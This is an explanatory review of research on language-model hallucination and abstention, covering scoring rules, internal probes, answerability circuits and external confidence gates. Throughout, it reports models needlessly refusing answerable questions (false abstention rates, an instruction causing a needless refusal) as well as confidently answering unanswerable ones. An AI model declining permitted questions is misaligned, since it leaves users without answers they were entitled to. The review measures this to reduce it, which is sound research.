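Under the usual scoring, in the first column of results, the precaution lowers every model's score, which gives developers who care about leaderboards a reason not to adopt it. In the other columns it raises every score. The second column is a weaker result than it looks because the procedure there is different. Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The third column shows that when errors are penalized, the precaution raises scores even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the rule also has an effect, since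 all four models scored higher under the penalty when they knew about it.

The experiment shows which method a developer would choose to maximise a score, but not that changing the scores would change what developers build. Nobody in the study trained a model under the new rules. The SimpleQA comparison gives some reason to doubt that the benchmarks are decisive, because OpenAI released a model that declined more than half the questions while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards. A possible reply is that declining lowered the model's accuracy score, and Kalai and colleagues want to remove that penalty.

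Benchmarks also differ from ordinary use, where, as the authors acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A model could therefore learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty. Tests with unstated penalties that vary with the stakes could measure whether a model recognises that a wrong capacity limit for a lift is worse than a wrong acronym, but someone would have to put a number on each harm. The proposed scoring also has only three outcomes (right, wrong and declined), so it has no category for a hedged answer or a biography with a single wrong date.

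The results at higher penalties in the same experiment raise the most serious doubt. At 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence and expect developers to correct it over time in response to scores of this kind. That can work only if a model, or something attached to it, can identify answers that are likely to be wrong.

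## Do models carry an internal signal of what they do not know?

When a model guesses but should decline, it may have no internal signal that its answer is doubtful, or it may have one that affects its output too little. To find out which, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property such as whether a question has an answer.

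Researchers often report the quality of such a signal as an AUROC. For answerability, this is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Familiar questions and familiar names

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they could answer a question. The researchers called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The target was the share of a model's sampled answers that were right, so seven right answers out of ten gave a target of 0.7.

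When models were trained to make this prediction on trivia alone, it also helped identify which maths, coding and story-completion questions they could answer, though it was poorly calibrated there. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included a text containing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the prediction only reflected how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's.

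In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a more specific signal. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four categories, one feature responded to known names and another to unknown ones. The second was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

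They tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Both features came from Gemma before its chat training, so the training seems to have used a signal that was already there.

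*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) described a similar arrangement in Claude. A "can't answer" circuit (a group of network parts that work together) is active by default, and familiar names switch it off. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the circuit can wrongly switch off, and the model hallucinates.

Birthdays illustrate this weakness because a researcher's name can appear on many papers that never mention their birthday. Ferrando and colleagues excluded names about which the model got only one fact right, so their experiment provides little evidence about cases where a model has partial knowledge of a person.

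### The margin between answering and declining

A preprint from September 2026 looks at how models decide between answering and declining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision just before the first token of the reply:

Δ(x) = z_c − z_a

Here z_a is the highest score among a list of 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot", "Unknown" and "I", and z_c is the highest score among all other tokens. The model leans towards answering if the margin Δ is zero or more, and towards declining if it is negative.

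The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The margin depends partly on how an answer would be worded. In the invented birthday example, it is about −0.3 if dates open with a month (7.6% against 10% for "I") and 1.1 if they open with a digit (30% against 10%). It still predicts behaviour well, since its sign matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Most mismatches were replies that started to answer and then reversed course.

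The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of three datasets:

- KUQ has questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with a passage, which in the unanswerable cases does not support any answer.
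- MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing in the unanswerable cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on every dataset, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.91. But it was zero or higher for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, so the models leaned towards answering them. This share ranged from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma model.

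The averages don't show that the main problem differed between datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, the models leaned towards answering 39% of unanswerable questions and towards declining 22% of answerable ones. On MuSiQue, the figures were 10% and 42%. Llama 3.1 8B was the most extreme case, with 1.6% and 74% on MuSiQue. Its margin still ranked the questions well there, with an AUROC of 0.875, but zero was the wrong cut-off. These models can therefore be too ready to decline as well as too ready to answer, and a different threshold would help with some of the errors.

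### Finding the components behind the decision

A language model of this type is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the network computes the token scores from the final total. We can therefore split the margin into contributions from individual components, if we treat a final rescaling step as fixed.

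To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each candidate, running from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and left the model itself unchanged. They then adjusted the dials in three steps:

1. They tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From those settings, they continued tuning with an added pressure towards 1. If a dial stayed below 0.5 anyway, they called its component abstention-promoting.
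3. From the same settings as in step 2, they tuned again with a pressure towards 0. If a dial stayed above 0.5, they called its component commitment-promoting.

Dials that only followed the pressure belonged to irrelevant components. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times per model from random starting points and kept components that received the same label at least eight times. The remaining components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 16 and 64 components, or a median of 5.2% of a model's components (range 2.0% to 11.8%). A preliminary filter had cut the candidates to fewer than 90 per model, but quadrupling the number of candidates in three models added at most three components to any circuit.

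The two labels describe how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not whether it pushes the model towards answering or declining. In the preprint's example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but is labelled "abstention-promoting" because turning it down helps the model decline the right questions. By the same rule, a component that adds 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as "commitment-promoting", although it pushes towards declining only when the question is unanswerable, as a warning signal should.

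Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones, and outnumbered them in the first 60% of the layers in all ten models. The margin rose until about 80% of the way through the network, both when the model wrongly answered and when it rightly declined. After that, it dropped sharply when the model declined. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to answer builds up early and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

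### Removing and amplifying components

Removing the commitment-promoting components changed the response from declining to answering on 31.7% of held-out questions, and from answering to declining on only 3.4%, although the components' name suggests that removing them should make a model decline more often. The AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. They conclude that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. The labelling rule suggests, more specifically, that some of them are warning signals.

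Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped 17.1% of questions towards answering and 7.8% towards declining. The AUROC barely changed, because most of the affected questions were borderline.

When the researchers tripled the outputs of the commitment-promoting components, false abstention, the share of answerable questions that the model declined to answer, fell from 0.320 to 0.210, but the share of unanswerable questions it answered rose from 0.296 to 0.418. The starting values differ slightly from the 27% above because they come from the held-out half of the questions. Tripling the outputs of the abstention-promoting components lowered the share of unanswerable questions answered to 0.197 and raised false abstention to 0.415. At this strength, the two groups have effects of about the same size.

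The effects differ only at extreme settings. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the commitment-promoting outputs by 1,000, false abstention almost disappeared, but when they did the same to the abstention-promoting outputs, the models still answered about 26% of unanswerable questions. They take this as evidence that the abstention side is too weak to guarantee that a model declines. But multiplying one component by 1,000 overwhelms the rest of the network and could garble the output. Garbled output would usually begin with a token outside the list of 17, so it would count as an answer. Multiplying random components by the same amount could rule this out, but they report a random comparison only for removing components.

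### A classifier that reads the circuit

The circuit is useful in practice only if its activity predicts answerability better than the model's own margin does. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict each question's answerability from the contributions of the circuit's components. The table averages results over the ten models and three datasets. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions to answer or decline.

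| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit classifier | Contributions of 16 to 64 components | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| HaMI | Activations at selected tokens of a reply | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Model's own margin | Δ, with a threshold of zero | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Random components | As many components from outside the circuit | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| HaloScope | A direction in the activations linked to hallucination | 0.71 | 0.67 |
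| Multi-LLM | Feedback from other language models | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MERA | Probes that estimate the model's error | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| INSIDE | Similarity of activations across ten answers | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The comparison with random components is good evidence that the circuit holds more relevant information than other parts of the network. The narrow lead over HaMI suggests that much of this information can be obtained without locating the circuit. Semantic entropy and INSIDE measure inconsistency between repeated answers, so they can fail to detect an unfounded answer that the model gives every time.

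The classifier reduced false abstention from 0.320 to 0.127 but reduced hallucination much less. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the published accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell only from about 0.30 to 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined. Part of the improvement may also come from tuning, since the researchers tuned the threshold for the classifier but fixed it at zero for the margin.

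Accuracy rose most on KUQ, from 0.71 to 0.92, and by 7 or 8 percentage points on the other two datasets. In KUQ, the wording of a question often shows that nobody can answer it, so a classifier can do well by learning what such questions look like. However, the method also raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it had not trained on.

The preprint's two case studies show how rough the labels can be. In one, Llama 3.2 3B answered "yes" when asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. KUQ lists this question as unanswerable, though many people would accept a cautious yes. In the other, Ministral 3B was given a passage on a Scottish election stating that many key Labour figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures returned. It replied that Labour's "did not return". This corrects the false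 premise, but it counts as an unsupported answer because it doesn't open with an abstention.

An informal experiment on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, found a larger gap between the internal signal and the model's behaviour. A probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones. This evidence is weak because the two kinds of question came from different sources, which the probe may have learned to recognise, and because a small language model judged the replies, only 15 of which were checked by hand.

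The main limit of the Commit-Abstain Circuit is that Nguyen and colleagues studied questions with no supported answer but did not examine wrong answers to questions that have one. If a model names the wrong birthplace for a famous person, for example, their scoring still counts the decision to answer as correct.

### Errors that look like knowledge

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied those wrong answers. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, it might write "Portland" with no basis.

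To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the predicted words changed. They called an error "associated", like Chicago, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated", like Portland, if it wasn't. Llama made 1,406 associated errors (16% of the total) and 7,381 unassociated ones. Among the most popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, about 29% of errors were associated.

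Associated errors closely resembled correct answers inside the model. The name produced activations of similar strength, and similar amounts of information flowed from it to the end of the sentence. Detection methods that worked well on unassociated errors did poorly on associated ones. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
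|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues then trained Llama to decline, using 1,000 unassociated errors as examples and leaving 1,000 correct answers unchanged. On new sentences, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors such as "Chicago", about the same as the 29.5% it declined among sentences it had previously completed correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the sentences that had led to them.

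Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend strongly on the name, and correct answers also tend to depend strongly on it. They acknowledge this for the attention results but point out that other measurements, not used in the sorting, show the same pattern. The experiments don't prove that the activations contain no trace of the error, because they cover only short completions by two small models and the best probe still did better than chance.

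### Do the two findings conflict?

Nguyen and colleagues call hallucination a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the model contains signs that it should decline but answers anyway. By contrast, Cheang and colleagues argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that recall can produce falsehoods.

The measurements are compatible because they concern different properties. Nguyen and colleagues compare questions that have a supported answer with questions that don't. Cheang and colleagues compare right and wrong answers to answerable questions. The question of where Obama was born is answerable and concerns a familiar person, so it would not be expected to activate a circuit that detects unanswerable questions or a feature that detects unfamiliar names. A signal of missing knowledge can work well and still not activate when the model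 has learned something false or picked the wrong association.

The findings would conflict if either group extended its explanation to all hallucinations. Running the circuit classifier on associated errors could test this. If it separated them from correct answers, that would count against Cheang and colleagues' account. If it failed, the circuit would be an answerability detector and not a general explanation of why models hallucinate. Failure seems more likely on current evidence, since probes with access to the full activations at the last token reached only 0.69.

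An internal signal could help system builders handle questions about a stranger's birthday or next year's election. It would be much less useful for a common misconception about a celebrity, where checking the answer against an outside source works better.

### Missing evidence in videos

Models that interpret images and video also have to recognise when they lack evidence. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of test items. One item in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall may hide a collision, the video may stop before tumbling dice settle, or the question may ask about something that the video doesn't show. The score rewards models only if they treat the two differently:

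PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable items − abstention on answerable items)

A model scores zero if it always declines or never declines. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 when the prompt did not mention declining. It declined 49% of the unanswerable items and 1.5% of the answerable ones. Telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient made a large difference. A version of GPT-5 went from declining 9% of unanswerable items to 57%, while its false abstention rose only from 0.4% to 1.9%.

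To see whether the information was present without that instruction, the researchers trained probes on three open models. A probe could succeed by detecting the wall in a video rather than missing evidence in general, so they trained each probe on one type of item and tested it on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across twelve combinations. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each combination. The averages changed little when they used only the unanswerable items that the model had wrongly answered, so the signal was often present even when the model didn't act on it.

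To steer the models, Pramono and colleagues then subtracted the average activations for answerable items from those for unanswerable ones and added the resulting direction at a single layer. The table shows how often the steered models declined answerable items. Declining these items is a mistake, but the rate shows whether the direction affects behaviour.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that invites "I don't know" |
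|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

In Qwen, the signal could cause abstention only if the prompt already allowed it. Steering in the opposite direction reduced correct abstention on unanswerable items under both prompts, from 10% to 4% and from 67% to 32%. The researchers describe the ordinary prompt as blocking the path from signal to output. The block was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so this is not a general rule.

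The effect also depended on which type of missing evidence the directions were learned from. In Qwen, with the prompt that invited abstention, directions learned from items about hidden objects raised abstention on other types from 11% to 75%. Directions learned from unpredictable scenes, such as the tumbling dice, raised it only to 15%, though they worked well on scenes of the same kind. The model therefore seems to have several partly separate signals of missing evidence.

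## Can a separate gate decide which answers to withhold?

A system can decline to answer even if its model always guesses, because a gate outside the model can withhold any answer whose score falls below a threshold. Developers can put a gate around a model they can't retrain, such as a commercial one they access over the internet, and move the threshold without changing the model. The score comes from a confidence estimator, which rates how likely an answer is to be correct. If the estimator scores wrong answers as high as correct ones, the gate can't separate them.

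### What a gate can measure

The score that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities the model computed while generating the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6. Researchers usually report the reciprocal, here 1.67, as the answer's perplexity, and treat a high value as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Averaging keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens.

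A gate can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues called this P(True). Another option is stated confidence, where the model writes a figure such as "90%" in its reply. This works even when the supplier hides the token probabilities, but the figure is generated text like the rest of the reply and need not match how often the model is right.

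Checking whether repeated answers agree also needs only text. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used method, samples several more replies and checks whether they support or contradict the first. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses only one extra reply. It asked small models each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option, and withheld the answer if the choice changed in any way. Across four models and four tests, wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 20%, but the gate also withheld correct answers to 9% of questions, or about one in six of all correct answers.

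The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one test, a Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to a different answer. The method seems to detect unstable answers, and an irrelevant fifth option might work just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. After they fine-tuned two of the models on the tests, the models' confidence rose and thresholds based on token entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over possible tokens) helped much less, but the two-question method still worked.

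Finally, a gate can use a probe on the model's activations, like the probes in the previous section. This requires access to the model's internals and usually a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### Semantic entropy

Counting different answers overstates doubt when the differences are only in wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

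1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. A language model or a smaller classifier compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, which is low when most answers share a meaning and high when they scatter.

In the simpler version of the calculation, p_k is the share of answers in group k, and

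H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The entropy of ten answers can range from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which puts the example at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

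The entropy describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the system is about to release the answer that came up six times or the one that came up once. A gate that has to judge a specific answer could also use the share of samples in that answer's group, which is 0.6 or 0.1.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of tasks and models, including trivia, biology questions and maths word problems. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, which matters because users rarely ask the questions a developer trained on. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in today's models than in those tested, which had at most 70 billion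 parameters.

The grouping can go wrong. A Llama model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The classifier put these replies in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so the method flagged a correct answer. A question with several good answers causes a similar false alarm. If a user asks for the name of a French river, ten correct replies could name ten rivers.

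For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. They turned each claim into questions, had the model answer each question three more times, and checked whether the new answers agreed with the claim. Regenerating each sentence instead would also have picked up changes of topic, because one version might discuss a person's family and the next their profession.

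Calculating semantic entropy this way takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair must be checked in both directions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids generating repeated answers by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single run.

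### Which score works best?

A later comparison reached almost the opposite ranking. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. They excluded replies in which the model had already declined to answer. The table shows each detector's AUROC averaged over four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

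| Score | What the gate needs | Question answering | Maths | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on marked answers | Activations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | Token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | Activations | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Five more answers | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
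| Stated confidence | Text only | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Semantic entropy comes last or ties for last in every column, and even a probe trained to imitate it does better. One possible reason is that five answers, compared with the ten Farquhar and colleagues used, give only a crude measure of the spread of meanings, while a probe that learns from many questions can average out some of that noise. The datasets also differ, since Li and colleagues included multiple-choice questions, where the grouping has little variety of wording to remove. The probe at the top of the table also had training examples from the same dataset it was tested on. Neither study shows how much each difference matters.

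The lower figures in this comparison may also be slightly too high. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results falls below 0.5, though over a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.51. An uninformative detector should have an AUROC below 0.5 about half the time. The evaluation may have reversed any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round, which a developer can do only after seeing the correct answers.

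Performance is nonetheless roughly similar in both studies. A gate whose score has an AUROC of 0.78 can lower the error rate considerably, but at any useful threshold it will release some errors and withhold some good answers. On summaries, no method in the table exceeds an AUROC of 0.63. Asking the model whether its answer is true looks like a sensible starting point for question answering, because it takes little compute and needs no training data. It was much weaker on the multilingual test, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.63.

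### Errors that repeat

Suppose a model replies "Chicago" every time a user asks where Barack Obama was born. Ten sampled replies would form one group with a semantic entropy of 0, the same as for ten replies of the correct answer, "Honolulu", and sampling a hundred would not help. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) explains that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own output distribution, so it contains no information about whether that distribution matches the world.

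Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, and explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception. In their example of an arbitrary error, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Their test counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones, so the 0.790 already reflects some of these errors.

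Other scores share this weakness to differing degrees. Token probability and probes were much worse at detecting the "Chicago" errors in the previous section than at detecting baseless guesses. Asking the model to check its own answer can also fail, because the check relies on the same training. Semantic entropy did poorly on the unanswerable questions that Nguyen and colleagues used.

Disagreement among a model's answers is therefore a better reason to abstain than agreement is to answer. If a model gives five different birthdays for one person, at least four are wrong, but a model that gives the same birthday five times may either know the date or have learned the wrong one.

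### A gate with three signals

Hintsanen tried to make up for the weakness of any one score by averaging three. All of them work from text alone and range from 0 to 1:

- Self-consistency, A, is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- Paraphrase stability, P, is the overlap in wording between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased version.
- Citation coverage, C, is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. Without a text, it is 0.

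The gate computes a support deficit, S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. The three signals therefore have to add up to at least 1.35 for the gate to release an answer.

The main test used 50 hand-written questions. Ten came with a text that contained the answer. The system was supposed to decline the other 40, because the text lacked the answer, was only loosely related, contradicted a second text, or came with an instruction to answer confidently regardless. Hintsanen compared the gate with an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, and with a composite that withholds an answer if either the model declines or the gate blocks it. The table shows the share of questions that each arrangement handled correctly.

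| Arrangement | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 62% | 70% | 50% |
| Instruction only | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Gate only | 80% | 82% | 76% |
| Composite | 98% | 98% | 96% |

A program that always declines would score 80%, about the same as the gate on its own. Unlike that program, the gate answered all ten answerable questions, but it also let through many unsupported answers. Most of its failures for the two GPT-4o models came from the contradictory texts mentioned earlier. The answers it released on those texts had three signals of at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. An answer with all three minimums would still have a deficit of 0.54, just under the threshold.

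The instruction made both GPT-4o models decline one of the ten answerable questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo still gave three wrong or unsupported answers. Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism was sufficient alone and that they complement each other, but the figures support this only weakly. For the GPT-4o models, the composite did no better than the instruction and repeated its needless refusal. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it handled one more question correctly.

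Chance could explain a gain of that size. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini with the instruction alone declined all 100 questions, but the composite declined only 98. The composite withholds an answer when either part triggers a refusal, so it can only add to the instruction's refusals, and the difference presumably comes from random variation between runs.

That second test gives the best argument for the gate. It used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, supplied no text, and counted every answer as an error. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained as instructed on only 62 questions, and adding the gate raised this to 100. A fixed rule outside the model can therefore enforce a policy that a weaker model doesn't always follow. The gate didn't have to detect ignorance to do this, because C is 0 without a text, and even three identical answers then fail unless the rephrased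 question produces an overlap of at least 0.35. Correct answers would also fail if their wording varied.

The test used only fifty questions, too few to establish a low error rate. The composite released no unsupported answers from GPT-4o on the 40 questions it was supposed to decline, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 7%. For any one type of question, with only ten examples, it could be as high as 26%. The questions were also artificial, and each one took about 22 calls to a model. Hintsanen presents the work as a proof of concept and says that the gate adds no value if the composite doesn't beat the instruction in larger tests.

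### From a threshold to a promise

To promise an error rate, a developer tests the gate on a calibration set of questions with known answers and computes an upper bound on the true rate. For their CIC method, Dong and Shinnou also offer a tighter bound than the one shown earlier, using the exact probabilities of seeing a given number of errors.

Suppose the gate releases 400 calibration answers and 8 are wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. If the true rate were 3.6%, a sample of 400 would contain 8 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time, so 3.6% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. The developer can therefore promise an error rate of at most 5%, but not at most 3%. The looser bound would be 2% + √(ln 20 / 800), or 8.1%, which is too high to support either promise.

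To promise 3%, the developer would need about 900 released answers with the same observed error rate. Withheld answers don't count, so if the gate releases 40% of answers, the developer would need about 2,250 marked questions.

The 3.6% bound is valid for one threshold that the developer chose beforehand. If there are several candidates, the developer has to divide the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound among them. With 20 candidates, each bound has to hold with 99.75% confidence, and the bound for 8 errors in 400 rises to 4.9%. With 100 candidates it rises to 5.5%, and the same data no longer support a promise that the error rate is at most 5%.

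Developers can avoid the division by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou cite this procedure as the reason their implementation skips the correction, but their pseudocode continues after a failure and accepts any later threshold that passes. It also starts with a threshold that releases only one answer. The upper bound on the error rate is then 95% even if that answer is right, so a procedure that stopped at the first failure would end there. Getting the bound below 5% takes at least 59 released answers with no errors, so the sequence has to start with a threshold that releases at least that many.

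The researchers used semantic entropy as the score and randomly split each dataset 100 times into calibration and test questions. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with an error limit of 5%, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of the test questions and got 4.2% of those wrong, compared with 11.5% without a gate. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 24%, and in 34 of the 100 splits no threshold met the limit. Vicuna 7B got 41% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, and no threshold met the limit in any split. A guarantee can only make the system decline more questions, so it can't make a weak model or a weak score useful.

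The promise also counts as kept when no threshold is found, because a system that never answers makes no errors. This can mislead when thresholds are rarely found. For Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, a threshold met the 5% limit in only 14 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. Those splits probably passed by luck. When one threshold passes after many failed attempts, the 95% is not the chance that this particular threshold is safe.

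### Conformal methods

Conformal methods get their guarantees from ranks. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The software counts phrases that suggest impossibility or missing details, such as "impossible to determine", and stops the model if they become too frequent. The system can then abstain or ask the user for the missing information.

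To set the limit, the researchers run the model on solvable problems and record the highest frequency that each piece of reasoning reaches. With 99 such problems and a target of at most 5% wrongful halts, the limit is the 95th smallest of the 99 values. The value for a new solvable problem from the same source is equally likely to rank in any of the 100 places, and only the top five are above the limit. Because each value is a maximum over the whole text, the software can check every 250 tokens without a further correction for repeated checks.

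This calibration needs no examples of unanswerable questions, which is useful because nobody can list all the ways a question can be defective. But it does not guarantee that the rule will halt on such questions. The 5% limit applies only to the chance of halting on a solvable problem, so a rule that never halted would also meet it.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) bounds the same kind of false alarm while combining several scores. It converts each score to a p-value by ranking it against the scores for calibration questions that the model answers correctly. If 3 of 99 such questions look at least as suspicious as the new one, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 99), or 0.04. With three scores and a false-alarm limit of 10%, leaving aside a small safety margin, the method flags an answer if one p-value is at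 most 0.018, two are at most 0.036, or all three are at most 0.055.

Limiting a gate's false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it withholds, does not limit its risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a gate withholds 10% of the right ones. If it also withholds half of the 200 wrong answers, it releases 720 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a risk of 12%. If it withholds none of the wrong answers, the false-alarm rate is still 10%, but the risk is 22%.

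Conformal abstention instead calibrates the threshold to keep the share of all questions that get a wrong answer below a limit. This share can also differ from the risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. If 4% of all questions get a wrong answer and the system answers only half of all questions, 8% of its answers are wrong.

Conformal language modeling samples repeatedly and returns a set of answers that contains at least one acceptable answer with, say, 90% probability. As Dong and Shinnou note, this serves a different purpose from a system that must either give one answer or decline. When a question has two plausible answers, a short list may be more useful than an abstention. But for a stranger's birthday, the set would have to include most days of the year to reach 90%.

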